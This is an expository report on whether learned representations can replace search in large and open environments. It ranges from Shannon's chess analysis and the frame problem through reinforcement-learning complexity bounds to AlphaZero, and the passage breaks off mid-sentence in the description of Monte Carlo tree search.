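# Can learned representations handle open-world decisions that search cannot?

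## Why open environments have too many states to search

A computer program can choose an action in two broad ways, by searching or by using what it has learned from earlier examples. To search, it lists its possible actions, works out what each would lead to, repeats this from each resulting situation, and takes the first step of the sequence that ends best. A program that relies on learning instead recognises the kind of situation it is in and responds with little or no looking ahead. Most strong systems combine the two.

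A search program can examine every possibility, and so overlook none, only if someone can list the possibilities and the list is short enough to finish. Researchers disagree about how far learning can take over where those conditions fail, and about whether *scaling* (bigger models, more training data, more computation during training or while deciding) will be enough. People have counted the possibilities in games, which gives some idea of how badly search fails.

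### A tree with nine endings

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) illustrates search with a small tree in which White has three possible moves and Black has three possible replies to each, giving nine possible positions. Each position is scored by how good it is for White. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. White plays the first move because it has the highest value.

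Each position in the tree is a *state*, a description of everything about the situation at one moment that affects what happens next. Two chess boards can look identical and still be different states, because Shannon's definition also includes whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which decides who may castle), the last move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (which matters for the fifty-move rule).

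Each move is an *action*. The *branching factor* is the number of actions available at a typical step, here three, and the *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that matter for the decision, here two. Three times three gives nine endings. In general, a branching factor of b and a horizon of h give b^h sequences, so the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. *Brute-force search* means going through those sequences with little or no learned guidance.

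A *policy* is a rule that maps a state directly to an action. Even a bad rule counts, such as Shannon's example of numbering the legal moves and always playing the first. The numbers at the ends of the tree are *value estimates*, predictions of how well things will turn out from a state. Shannon's formula for them gave nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, then subtracted half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. He described the smaller coefficients as rough guesses.

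Shannon's formula gives the same score to any two positions with the same material, pawn weaknesses and number of moves, however different they look. Ignoring the other differences is usually sensible, but it makes the score badly misleading in the middle of a queen exchange, when White is a queen ahead for exactly one move. Shannon warned against applying the formula there. A *learned representation*, like his list of features, describes a situation by keeping some features and discarding others. The difference is that a system learns this internal description from data, whereas Shannon chose his features by hand.

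### How big the trees get

Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black allow roughly 1,000 continuations. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which makes 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible games. He added that a machine checking one game per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division gives a far larger figure, about 3 × 10^106 years.

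Shannon also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every possible chess position. It would need about 10^43 entries, which is still far too many to be practical. But that is smaller than the number of move sequences by a factor of 10^77, because many sequences lead to the same position. A value formula merges far more, since it gives many different positions the same score. Chess programs rely on this kind of merging, and neither Deep Blue nor, in Go, AlphaGo came close to searching its full game tree.

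Newer games have far more states. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes OpenAI's system for Dota 2, compares the game with chess and Go. In Dota 2, a video game, two teams of five heroes attack each other's bases. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on learning by trial and error in games, gives an estimate of 10^1685 states for StarCraft, a strategy game about building and commanding armies.

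| Game | Actions at a typical step | Steps in a game | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 35 | about 80 | about 10^43 positions, 10^120 games |
| Go | about 250 | about 150 | about 10^360 games (250^150) |
| StarCraft | 10^8 or 10^26 in StarCraft II, depending on the interface | not comparable | about 10^1685 states |
| Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000 | about 20,000 | above 10^78,000 action sequences for a single hero (8,000^20,000) |

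The right-hand column counts positions in some rows and sequences of moves in others, so its entries can't be ranked against each other. The StarCraft II entry needs particular caution because estimates for the game vary with the interface. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced a research interface to the game, counted about 10^8 possible actions with a point-and-click control scheme. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which trains agents on recorded human games, put the figure at about 10^26 per step in its own interface. These figures differ by eighteen orders of magnitude for the same game, so the size of a search problem depends partly on how it is described.

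More data alone does not overcome these numbers. Even with millions of human replays available, *AlphaStar Unplugged* describes it as almost impossible for the data to include most combinations of state and action. A program that only remembered what had worked would nearly always be in a state it had not seen before. A program therefore has to treat new states as similar to old ones, and its decisions will be good only if it picks the right similarities.

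StarCraft and Dota 2 also hide part of the state from the player. A StarCraft player has to send out scouts to find the enemy, whereas a chess player sees the whole board. This is called *partial observability*, and it means that several different states may produce the same observation. Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player sees the other's pieces, has almost the same rules as ordinary chess but has to be searched very differently. The program has to consider every arrangement of enemy pieces consistent with what it knows, and it may have to use moves to learn where those pieces are.

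### A large environment is not yet an open one

Dota 2 is a large game, but its programmers defined every hero, spell and effect, and a learning system can play it repeatedly until it has seen most of what tends to happen. In an *open environment*, the relevant facts, rules and possible events are not all listed in advance, and new ones may appear. Part of the state is usually hidden too, and the agent may have to work out the rules as it goes.

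*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) defines the challenge more strictly. Under its definition, open-world AI deals with sudden, unannounced changes that make an agent perform worse because its designers did not anticipate the conditions or its training data did not cover them. The agent has to notice the change, work out what kind of change it is and adjust, all with little time and little experience. A company that collects data from its self-driving cars and ships a better version the next month does not meet this definition, because engineers are doing the adapting. Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) in its usual form does not meet it either, because it tends to need millions of attempts.

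Their article reports on SAIL-ON, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. It sorted novelties into eight types and illustrated each with a change to chess. In one example, the board gains extra columns. In others, rooks and bishops swap starting squares, a side that captures a piece loses its own piece as well, all pieces slide forward one square every three turns, captured pieces return after a delay, or a player must capture one piece of each type to win.

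These changes barely affect Shannon's estimate. The game with sliding pieces has about as many positions as ordinary chess, but a program that keeps searching under the old rules will make mistakes however far it looks ahead, and a faster computer won't fix this. Openness is therefore a separate problem from size. Search relies on predicting what follows from an action, and in an open environment those predictions may be out of date.

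In SAIL-ON, agents also did not always need to detect a novelty accurately to cope with it, and classifying the novelty did not help them much. Some agents carried on because their method never depended on the detail that had changed. This gives some reason to hope that a representation that discards the right details will survive surprises, but that is hard to prove. The programme kept its novelties secret from the people designing the agents, which is more than most evaluations do, but the evaluators still had to think of them, and Holder and colleagues concede that true open-world tasks are the ones nobody has considered yet.

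### A robot at a front door

Suppose a delivery robot arriving at a front door with a parcel could consult 300 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the doorbell works, whether anyone is in, whether it is raining, whether the parcel is fragile, and whether the neighbour's car is blue. These facts allow 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 states, for a decision that a person makes in a couple of seconds.

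If the robot knew all 300 answers, it would be in exactly one of the 2^300 states, and a search starting there would never visit most of the others. With four actions (ring, wait, leave the parcel, go away) and six steps, there are only 4,096 sequences to examine. The number of states becomes a problem if the robot needs the right action ready for every state, as in Shannon's dictionary, or if it cannot check the facts. Each fact it cannot check doubles the number of situations it may be in, and a thorough search has to try its plans in all of them.

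If only 20 of the facts matter, the robot can remove almost all of the difficulty by ignoring the other 280. That leaves about a million states (2^20 is 1,048,576). Even if the robot can't check any of the 20 facts, trying 4,096 plans in each state takes about four billion trials, which is slow but well within a computer's capacity.

The robot still has to work out which 280 of the 300 facts it can ignore. There are about 7.5 × 10^30 ways to choose the 20 it keeps, so it cannot find the right set by trying them all. Dropping a relevant fact can also do more harm than keeping an irrelevant one. If the robot keeps the colour of the neighbour's car, it doubles its work. If it drops the fact that the parcel contains insulin, which has to stay cold, it may leave the parcel on a sunny doorstep. Most parcels do not contain insulin, so a robot with this defect could work for months without a recorded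 failure. Whether the fact matters also depends on other facts. On a cold day, with the recipient due home in five minutes, leaving the insulin on the doorstep is probably fine.

Even this version understates the difficulty, because it relies on somebody having written the list of 300. A real door might have a handwritten note asking couriers to go round the side because of a wasps' nest, which isn't on the list.

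### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The worry that there are too many possibilities to search is old, and it seriously harmed AI research in Britain. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. The Council published his survey, with comments by others, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill singled out one general cause of twenty-five years of disappointment, which was that researchers had not accounted for the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge as the number of pieces increases.

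He observed that in automated theorem proving the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out any gain in computing power. By Shannon's figures, each pair of chess moves multiplies the work by 1,000, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only one pair further ahead in the same time, and one a million times faster only two.

Lighthill also argued that the programs that did work relied on human knowledge about one particular kind of problem, which their programmers had built in. A program for finding a path through a network of states, for instance, needed a person's estimate of how close each state was to the goal. On this view, the intelligence came from the programmers. He doubted that learning would help much, and thought speech recognisers that improved with experience were feasible only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. He was wrong about that, since learned speech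 recognisers now transcribe dictated text messages. But his objection was fair, because a system that needs a person to tell it what to look at isn't coping by itself.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (1974) that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that "heuristic" ordinarily meant a device for reducing it. Lighthill had praised the automatic landing of aircraft as a success for conventional engineering. McCarthy pointed out that those aircraft had radio signals to guide them and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. He argued that landing on an unprepared dirt strip, which might have cows or potholes on it, would require AI.

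The exchange drew the distinction between closed and open environments half a century ago, and McCarthy had the better argument. He had no method for landing among the cows, but he wrote that any problem solver, human or machine, has to isolate the relevant information from all its previous experience. He also wrote that most researchers wanted better ways of representing knowledge before they expected machines to acquire much of it automatically. Systems that learn their representations from data instead acquire knowledge and learn how to represent it at the same time.

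### The frame problem, twice

In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a version of this difficulty in logic, which they called the *frame problem*. People have since used the name for two distinct questions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the original, technical version of the problem with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden. The object is now blue and in the garden, but the two rules do not imply this, because they do not rule out that moving an object also changes its colour. The programmer has to add that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. With M actions and N properties, this takes nearly M × N extra statements. A delivery robot with 50 actions and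 300 properties to track would need close to 15,000.

The obvious fix is a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they have changed. This rule has an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, moving an object doesn't normally change its color, but moving it into a pot of paint does. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Logicians spent years developing systems that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, and they largely succeeded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the technical problem as more or less solved.

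Philosophers meanwhile gave the name "frame problem" to a broader question, how a thinking thing decides what is relevant. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, thought these later objections to computer models of the mind were only superficially related to the original, and solving the logical puzzle does not answer them. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the cup's location changes, as does that of any spoon inside it, but the room's temperature does not. A robot with a modest database can check every entry for such changes, but one that knows as much as a person cannot do so each time it moves an arm.

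Programmers usually had the robot update the facts its action obviously touched and leave the rest alone, which takes little computation but misses less obvious changes. Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant does not help much, since relevance depends on the job. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, being able to fill the cup matters if the job is making tea, and the bare patch of shelf matters if the job is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because the robot needs the context to pick out the relevant features and needs relevant features to recognise the context. Jerry Fodor argued that there is no limit in advance on what might matter.

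One reply is that people often make this mistake too, forgetting the spoon for example, so a robot should not be held to a higher standard. Fodor answered that this does not explain how a person or a robot decides what to consider and what to ignore. Each side seems partly right. A robot that made no more errors than a competent person would be useful, even without proof that it had overlooked nothing. But people make impressively few errors given how much they ignore, and the reply does not explain how a machine could do the same.

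The debate also assumed a machine that stores its knowledge as separate sentences and has to select which ones to look up. A trained neural network has no such list to search, so computing time is much less of a worry. Relevance may still be a problem, because a network learns to respond to whatever mattered in its training data. If cold medicine never came up there, nothing in training would have taught the network to track it.

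### Cost, coverage and relevance

In this report, *the gap* is the difference between what a good decision in an open environment may depend on and what a system can examine or has learned to handle. People who claim that learning has closed the gap, or that more scaling will, often have different achievements in mind. Three tests help to distinguish these achievements.

One test is whether the system can make the decision with the computation and time available. Brute-force search fails this test even in chess. Any policy that picks a move immediately passes, including Shannon's policy of always playing the first legal move, so passing this test alone is weak evidence that a system makes good decisions.

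*Coverage* means that the decision still holds in situations absent from training. A very large training set can make such situations rare without making the system better at handling them, so a high average score is weak evidence of coverage. A game with altered rules, or a town where the robot has never made deliveries, is a harder and more informative test.

The *relevance* test is whether the system finds out for itself which inputs matter. If engineers hand the robot its 20 facts, it may deliver parcels cheaply and reliably all over the country, but it hasn't passed this test, because the engineers chose the facts. To pass, the robot would have to start from everything its sensors and records contain, ignore the blue car, and read the note about the wasps.

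## What theory says a good representation can save

Suppose a piece on a 10 by 10 grid can move up, down, left or right. There are 4^20 sequences of twenty moves, about 1.1 × 10^12, but only 100 squares the piece can be on. A program looking for the shortest route between two squares doesn't need to know how the piece reached its current square. It can mark each square when a route first reaches it and drop every later route to it, so it finishes after trying at most 400 moves, four from each square.

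The saving from removing duplicate states shrinks as more facts matter. If the grid has a locked door and the piece may or may not be carrying the key, there are 200 states. If it has twenty switches that open and close doors, there are 100 × 2^20, or about 10^8. An open environment has too many distinct states to search even without duplicates, so a program also has to merge states that differ. Theorists have worked out when it can do this safely.

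### Merging states that differ

Most of the theory concerns *Markov decision processes*. Such a process has a set of states and a set of actions. Each action in each state has a reward (a number for how good the immediate result is) and a probability for each possible next state. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over the horizon.

Now sort the states into groups. The sorting is a *bisimulation* if any two states s and t in the same group meet two conditions for every action a:

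- the reward is the same, R(s, a) = R(t, a);
- the chance of moving into each group G is the same, P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a).

The two states may lead to different next states, as long as they lead to each group with the same probability. Two front doors that differ only in the colour of the neighbour's car belong in the same group if the colour never affects a reward, directly or indirectly.

Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) proved in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* that a program can find the best policy for the original problem by planning with groups of states, provided the states in each group offer the same rewards and lead to each group with the same probabilities. The proof works backwards from the last step. With one step left, states in the same group have equal values because they offer the same rewards. With two steps left, their values are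 equal again, because they offer the same rewards and are equally likely to reach groups whose members have equal values. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step.

Small errors add up, however. If rewards within a group differ by up to ε but the transitions still match, the resulting policy can lose as much as 2Hε in reward over H steps. With ε = 0.01, the loss could reach 0.4 over twenty steps, which is a lot if the whole task is worth 1.

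Bisimulation is also stricter than a decision usually needs, because it separates states that differ only in the results of bad actions. More seriously, a program has to know the rewards and transitions before it can check the two conditions. An agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know them, so it has to learn which states to merge and risk getting some wrong.

In *Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces*, Bagatella, Olšák and colleagues (2021) built a planner that learns this from images. They tested it on three kinds of puzzle: ordinary mazes, mazes on ice where the piece slides until it hits something, and DigitJump, an 8 by 8 grid of handwritten digits where each digit gives the length of the next jump. Their program turns each image into a point on a sphere in 16 dimensions. A *world model*, a learned model of what follows from an action, then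 predicts where the point will move.

If trained on prediction alone, the program could map every image to the same point, which would make every prediction correct. To prevent this, the researchers also trained it to identify the action connecting two successive points and to keep successive points at least 0.1 apart. During planning, the program treats two points as the same state if they lie within 0.05 of each other, and searches as one would on the grid.

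When the program planned once and followed the plan without checking the results, merging raised its success rate from 27% to 43% in the mazes and from 31% to 76% in DigitJump. Without merging, it met so many apparently new states that it had to discard most of them at random. When the program also checked its predictions against what happened and replanned when they were wrong, it solved 91% of mazes and every DigitJump level. Correcting the model's errors therefore helped more than merging did in the mazes.

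The planner also needed varied training levels. It solved 25% of unseen DigitJump levels after training on 200 levels, 79% after 500 and 99% after 1,000. These results are evidence of coverage, but only mild evidence, because the same generator produced the training and test levels.

Bagatella and colleagues describe the saving as a reduction from exponential to linear. It is linear in the number of states and transitions, so it depends on the environment having few of them. Their assumptions include slowly growing state spaces and discrete actions. The bisimulation guarantee doesn't carry over either, so two images within 0.05 of each other may not behave alike.

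### Sampling instead of enumerating

Planning gets harder when an action can lead to many different next states by chance. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) presents a planning method whose running time doesn't depend on the number of states. It requires a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a randomly drawn next state and reward.

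From the current state, the planner simulates each of its k actions C times. It repeats this from each sampled next state, down to depth H. Then it works backwards, averaging over the C samples of each action and taking the best action at each state. This takes roughly (kC)^H simulator calls.

The number of states does not appear in that formula because the accuracy of an average depends on the number of samples and how much they vary, and hardly at all on the size of the population. This is why an opinion poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. Kearns and colleagues proved that a sampled tree covering a vanishing fraction of the full one is enough to choose a near-optimal action.

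The number of simulator calls, however, grows exponentially with the horizon. With four actions and ten samples of each, looking five steps ahead takes about 10^8 calls, and looking ten steps ahead takes about 10^16. At a million calls a second, that is under two minutes for five steps and more than 300 years for ten. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, note that Kearns and colleagues also showed that any planner with only a simulator faces exponential growth in the horizon unless it has extra structure to exploit.

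A good value estimate is one such structure. If the planner could look five steps ahead and then trust an estimate of each state's value, it could replace the 300-year search with the two-minute one. This comparison probably shows most clearly what a representation can save in search. The planner would still need an accurate simulator and an accurate value estimate, and nobody supplies either in an open environment.

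### When the agent sees only part of the state

So far the agent has always known which state it was in. Under partial observability, it has to infer its probable state from its past observations, and its plan has to cover every possible history of observations. With four actions and six steps, the delivery robot had only 4,096 fixed sequences. If it also gets a yes-or-no observation after each action, a plan has 63 decision points (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) with four choices at each, so there are 4^63, or about 8.5 × 10^37, possible plans.

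Computer scientists measure this difficulty by how the time or memory needed grows with the size of the problem, n. A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in time that grows polynomially, like n² or n³. Nobody knows such a method for an *NP-hard* problem, and most researchers believe there isn't one. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Its hardest members, the *PSPACE-complete* problems, are probably harder still.

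Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best policy is in P when the agent sees the whole state, but PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon when it sees only part. Even the fully observed case may be impractical, because the running time is polynomial in the number of states, and the delivery robot had 2^300 states.

They also concluded that, even after unlimited computation beforehand, the agent most likely could not in general act optimally with only polynomial time and memory while deciding. Training a network is computation beforehand, so this limit applies to learned policies as much as to planners.

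Approximating the best policy can also be hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, polynomial-time methods that guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best probably don't exist. *On the Complexity of Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* shows that even a very weak approximation is NP-hard if the agent observes nothing. Considering only policies with short descriptions puts the problem in the class NP^PP, according to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*. This is a theoretical improvement, but the class still includes every problem in NP.

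Planning is even harder when the horizon has no limit. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm, however fast the computer running it, can always determine whether there is a plan that reaches its goal with more than a given probability.

These proofs concern the hardest cases, and people cope with partly hidden situations all day. Either everyday situations are much easier than the worst case or people make do with policies well short of optimal, and probably both are true. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) showed in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that if observations are informative enough to distinguish different beliefs about the state, a short window of recent observations is nearly as good as the whole history, and planning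 time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. A robot with a blurry camera would meet this condition, but one that needs to know what is inside a sealed parcel would not.

### Good features may not be enough

Shannon's chess formula is a weighted sum of features. Neural networks that estimate values often end the same way, with a weighted sum of whatever features the earlier layers have learned. Theorists write this as

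Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a),

where φ(s, a) is a list of d features for taking action a in state s, and θ is a list of d weights. Q(s, a) is the *action value*, the total reward to expect from taking that action and then following some policy, usually the best one.

Suppose an agent is given d features, and some choice of d weights on them gives nearly correct action values in every state. The agent then only has to find those weights. In supervised learning, the number of labelled examples needed for this kind of problem grows polynomially with d, regardless of the number of possible inputs. One might expect the same of an agent that learns by trial and error.

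Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a good representation does not guarantee sample-efficient learning. Their hard case is a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each level, and exactly one final state has a reward of 1. With 20 levels, the tree has 524,288 final states, and the agent can do no better than try them until it finds the right one.

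They then gave each state in this tree a random direction in d-dimensional space as its features. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and once d is around H/δ², there is room for 2^H of them, all perpendicular to within an error of δ. If the weights θ point in the direction of the state that leads to the reward, the weighted sum is 1 for that state and within δ of 0 for all the others on its level, which is almost exactly right. But an agent can choose these weights only if it already knows where the reward is.

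The lower bound on the number of attempts is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of three quantities: the number of states, 2^H and exp(dδ²/16). Here H is the horizon, d is the number of features and δ is the error, on a scale where total reward lies between 0 and 1. With 4,096 features and an error of 0.1, the third quantity is about 13, so the bound rules out almost nothing. With an error of 0.3, that quantity is about 10^10, and for long horizons learning becomes impossible in practice. In the worst case, better features may therefore not help at all until the error falls below roughly √(H/d), at which point they help enormously.

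The result holds even if the agent knows exactly where every action leads and lacks only the rewards, so a perfect model of the transitions wouldn't help. Du and colleagues also proved a similar bound for features that can represent the best policy exactly. They point out that an agent that can watch an expert avoids the difficulty, because the expert goes straight to the reward, and copying a policy of this kind takes only a polynomial number of examples. This may be one reason so many successful systems start from human games, text or driving.

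Weisz and colleagues constructed problems in which the features express the best action values exactly, so the error δ is zero. A planner with a simulator still needs a number of queries that is exponential in either the number of features or the horizon.

Their environment has one good action among exponentially many, and choosing it at the start is worth at least 0.25 more than any alternative. A planner that hasn't found this action can detect traces of it only at the last step, where the differences in value are exponentially small and obscured by random rewards. Those final rewards are the only random part of the environment. If they were also deterministic, an earlier theorem by Wen and Van Roy would apply, and the agent could make at most d bad choices, however many times it played.

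A test with exponentially many actions and exponentially small differences between them may seem unfair, so *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) requires the best action in every state to beat the next best by a clear margin. This margin makes learning tractable with a simulator but not without one, at least when there are still exponentially many actions.

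In their example, each ordinary action has at most an even chance of letting the attempt continue, so fewer than one attempt in 500,000 reaches the twentieth step. Before then, the agent learns something useful only if it happens to choose the right action. A simulator can start an attempt at the twentieth step, but a robot in a street has to get through the first nineteen every time.

### Which assumptions make learning tractable

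Researchers have found several extra assumptions that remove the exponential. In the table, "simulator" means the agent can try any action from any state, and "trial and error" means it can only act and see what happens.

| What the features express | Extra assumption | Access | Attempts needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action values, with an error above about √(H/d) | none | known transitions | exponential | Du and colleagues |
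| Best action values, exactly | none | simulator | exponential | Weisz and colleagues |
| Best action values, exactly | transitions and rewards deterministic | trial and error | polynomial | Wen and Van Roy, as reported by Weisz and colleagues |
| Best action values, exactly | clear margin for the best action | simulator | polynomial | Wang and colleagues |
| Best action values, exactly | clear margin for the best action | trial and error | exponential | Wang and colleagues |

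A stronger assumption is that the features can express the action values of every policy, including bad ones. *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, 2023) showed that an agent can then learn a near-optimal policy by trial and error in a polynomial number of attempts. In some states, every action is worth about the same whatever the agent does later. The agent learns which states these are, follows an arbitrary fixed rule in them, and solves the simpler problem that remains.

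Of these results, this one comes closest to passing the relevance test, since the agent finds out for itself what it can ignore. It passes only in part, because someone else still has to supply the features, and the method needs an impractical amount of computation.

Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, removed the computational obstacle for environments where transitions are deterministic, though the starting state and the rewards may be random. Their algorithm stops changing its policy in states it has explored well, so that old data stay valid. After T attempts, the average shortfall per attempt is guaranteed to be at most about dH³/√T, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. With ten features and twenty steps, this bound takes about 6 billion attempts to fall to 1, out of a possible total of 20. The algorithm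 may do far better than its guarantee, but a polynomial bound can clearly still allow an impractical number of attempts.

Relaxing the assumption slightly makes the problem hard again. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) shows that if the features express the values of only a given set of policies, finding a policy nearly as good as the best in that set is NP-hard, even with a simulator.

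When nobody knows which features matter, including every feature that might can violate a popular assumption called *Bellman completeness*. Roughly, it requires that if the features can express an estimate of the next state's value, they can also express the estimate that follows for the present state. Ke and colleagues observe that adding features can break this, because the features can then express more estimates of the next state's value, and the requirement applies to each of them. The assumption about every policy's values still holds when features are added, but each added feature increases d, and with it the number of attempts needed.

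The lower bounds all concern the worst environment in a class. No method succeeds in every environment whose values the features express well, but a particular street or software project may be much easier. In the tree, nothing indicates success until the end, whereas a robot on its way to the wrong house can usually see the wrong number on the gate. Du and colleagues say that their examples aren't pathological, since almost any random features make the tree hard. This is a fair defence of the features, but it doesn't show that actual environments resemble the tree.

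The positive results also don't show that real environments are easy. Nearly all of them assume *realizability*, meaning that the features can express the true model or value function. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this assumption as universal in such work. It is reasonable in a closed game with enough features, but in an open environment it means assuming that the features capture everything that will ever matter.

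### When the world is bigger than the agent

*The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (Javed and Sutton, 2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that in many decision problems the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent can neither perceive the whole state nor store the right value or action for every state, so it has to rely on approximations however long it trains.

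They expect this to remain true as computers get faster, because better hardware also brings richer sensors, which give the agent more to process, and because the world contains other agents running on the same improved hardware. They therefore argue for agents that keep learning while they act. For example, if a city has 50 districts and 20 different facts matter in each, an agent with a fixed representation needs room for 1,000 facts. An agent that relearns what matters whenever it enters a new district needs room for only 20, provided it relearns quickly enough, which is difficult given the lower bounds on learning.

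The hypothesis is a plausible description of cities and economies, but it isn't a theorem. Even if it holds, a given decision in a vast environment can depend on very little, just as the grid has 10^12 paths but only 100 squares. The relevant size is what remains after the best possible merging. Nobody knows how to measure that for an open environment, and Javed and Sutton don't claim to have done so.

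Relevance depends on the job, so how much remains after merging also depends on how many different jobs the agent has to do. An agent that must be ready for any instruction, such as delivering to the house next to the blue car, can safely discard much less.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this point in *General Agents Contain World Models*. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made up of several steps in sequence. If it achieves every goal up to a certain length with nearly the best possible probability, its choices are enough to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities approximately.

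The proof shows how to extract these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on some unknown fraction of pushes. An experimenter asks the agent to push it 100 times and lets it choose between two goals: the door opens at most 60 times, or it opens more than 60 times. The test is set up so that the agent's first action reveals its choice. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. The experimenter repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 60, and the number at which the agent switches goals, divided by 100, estimates the probability that a push opens the door. The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the goal's length.

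Richens and colleagues also prove that agents pursuing only immediate, one-step goals need not contain such a model. Such an agent only has to identify the best action, which it can do without estimating how likely any outcome is.

The theorem counts against the idea that a system could become generally capable without modelling its environment. If Javed and Sutton are also right, no agent in a big world can be near-optimal at every long goal unless the world is regular enough for an accurate model of it to fit inside the agent. Otherwise, the agent could be competent at only some goals.

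But the theorem doesn't cover hidden states or changing rules, which are what make an environment open. An agent that is good at only a limited range of goals need only contain a model of what affects those goals. The theorem also concerns information that an experimenter can recover from an agent's behaviour, so experiments on trained networks are needed to find out whether their internal activity contains anything like a map or a board.

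## Trading search for learning in chess, Go and Hex

In theory, sparse sampling with a reliable value estimate can cut a search from centuries to minutes. Board games are a good place to test such savings in practice because researchers can vary a program's search time and its training independently.

### From 200 million positions a second to 60 thousand

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. It followed Shannon's basic design, but its formula had many more features, which strong human players helped to choose. It also used alpha-beta search, which saves time by dropping a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it already has. Stockfish, a free program that later became one of the strongest in the world, worked in much the same way.

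AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the chess program Stockfish while examining far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games of their 100-game match and drew the other 72. In a longer test, described in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the speeds were 60 thousand and 60 million, and AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six. According to chess24, a chess news site, AlphaZero still came out ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and fell behind only at a thirtieth.

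Examining fewer positions doesn't necessarily mean doing less computation. AlphaZero ran a large neural network on every position, using four of Google's specialised chips (TPUs), while Stockfish did a little arithmetic on each position using 44 ordinary processor cores. Before AlphaZero's first match, DeepMind also used 5,000 TPUs for about nine hours to generate practice games. The same chip time would keep the four-TPU match machine running for about fifteen months.

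Stockfish's developers have adopted learning too. Stockfish 16 scores positions with a small neural network, trained on the estimates of an earlier version that used human rules of thumb. Each move changes only a few squares, so the program can update the network's first layer instead of recomputing it, which keeps the search fast. Most leading chess programs now combine learned evaluation with extensive search. The reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton drew a general conclusion from this history in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which researchers still debate.

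### How a policy narrows the tree and a value estimate shortens it

With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 30^6 = 729 million ways to play the next six turns. If a policy picks the three most promising moves each time, only 3^6 = 729 remain. But a chess game lasts about 80 turns, and even three moves per turn would give about 10^38 complete games. The program also needs a value estimate, so that it can stop after a few turns and predict the result from there.

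Discarding moves altogether is risky. If the policy's three moves include the best one 95% of the time, the chance of keeping the best move at all six turns is only about 74%. AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, avoid this by delaying unpromising moves instead of deleting them. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the method, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. For each move a in each position s, the program stores three numbers: P, the probability that the policy gave the move; N, how often the search has tried it; and Q, the average value of the positions it has led to. Then the program repeats four steps:

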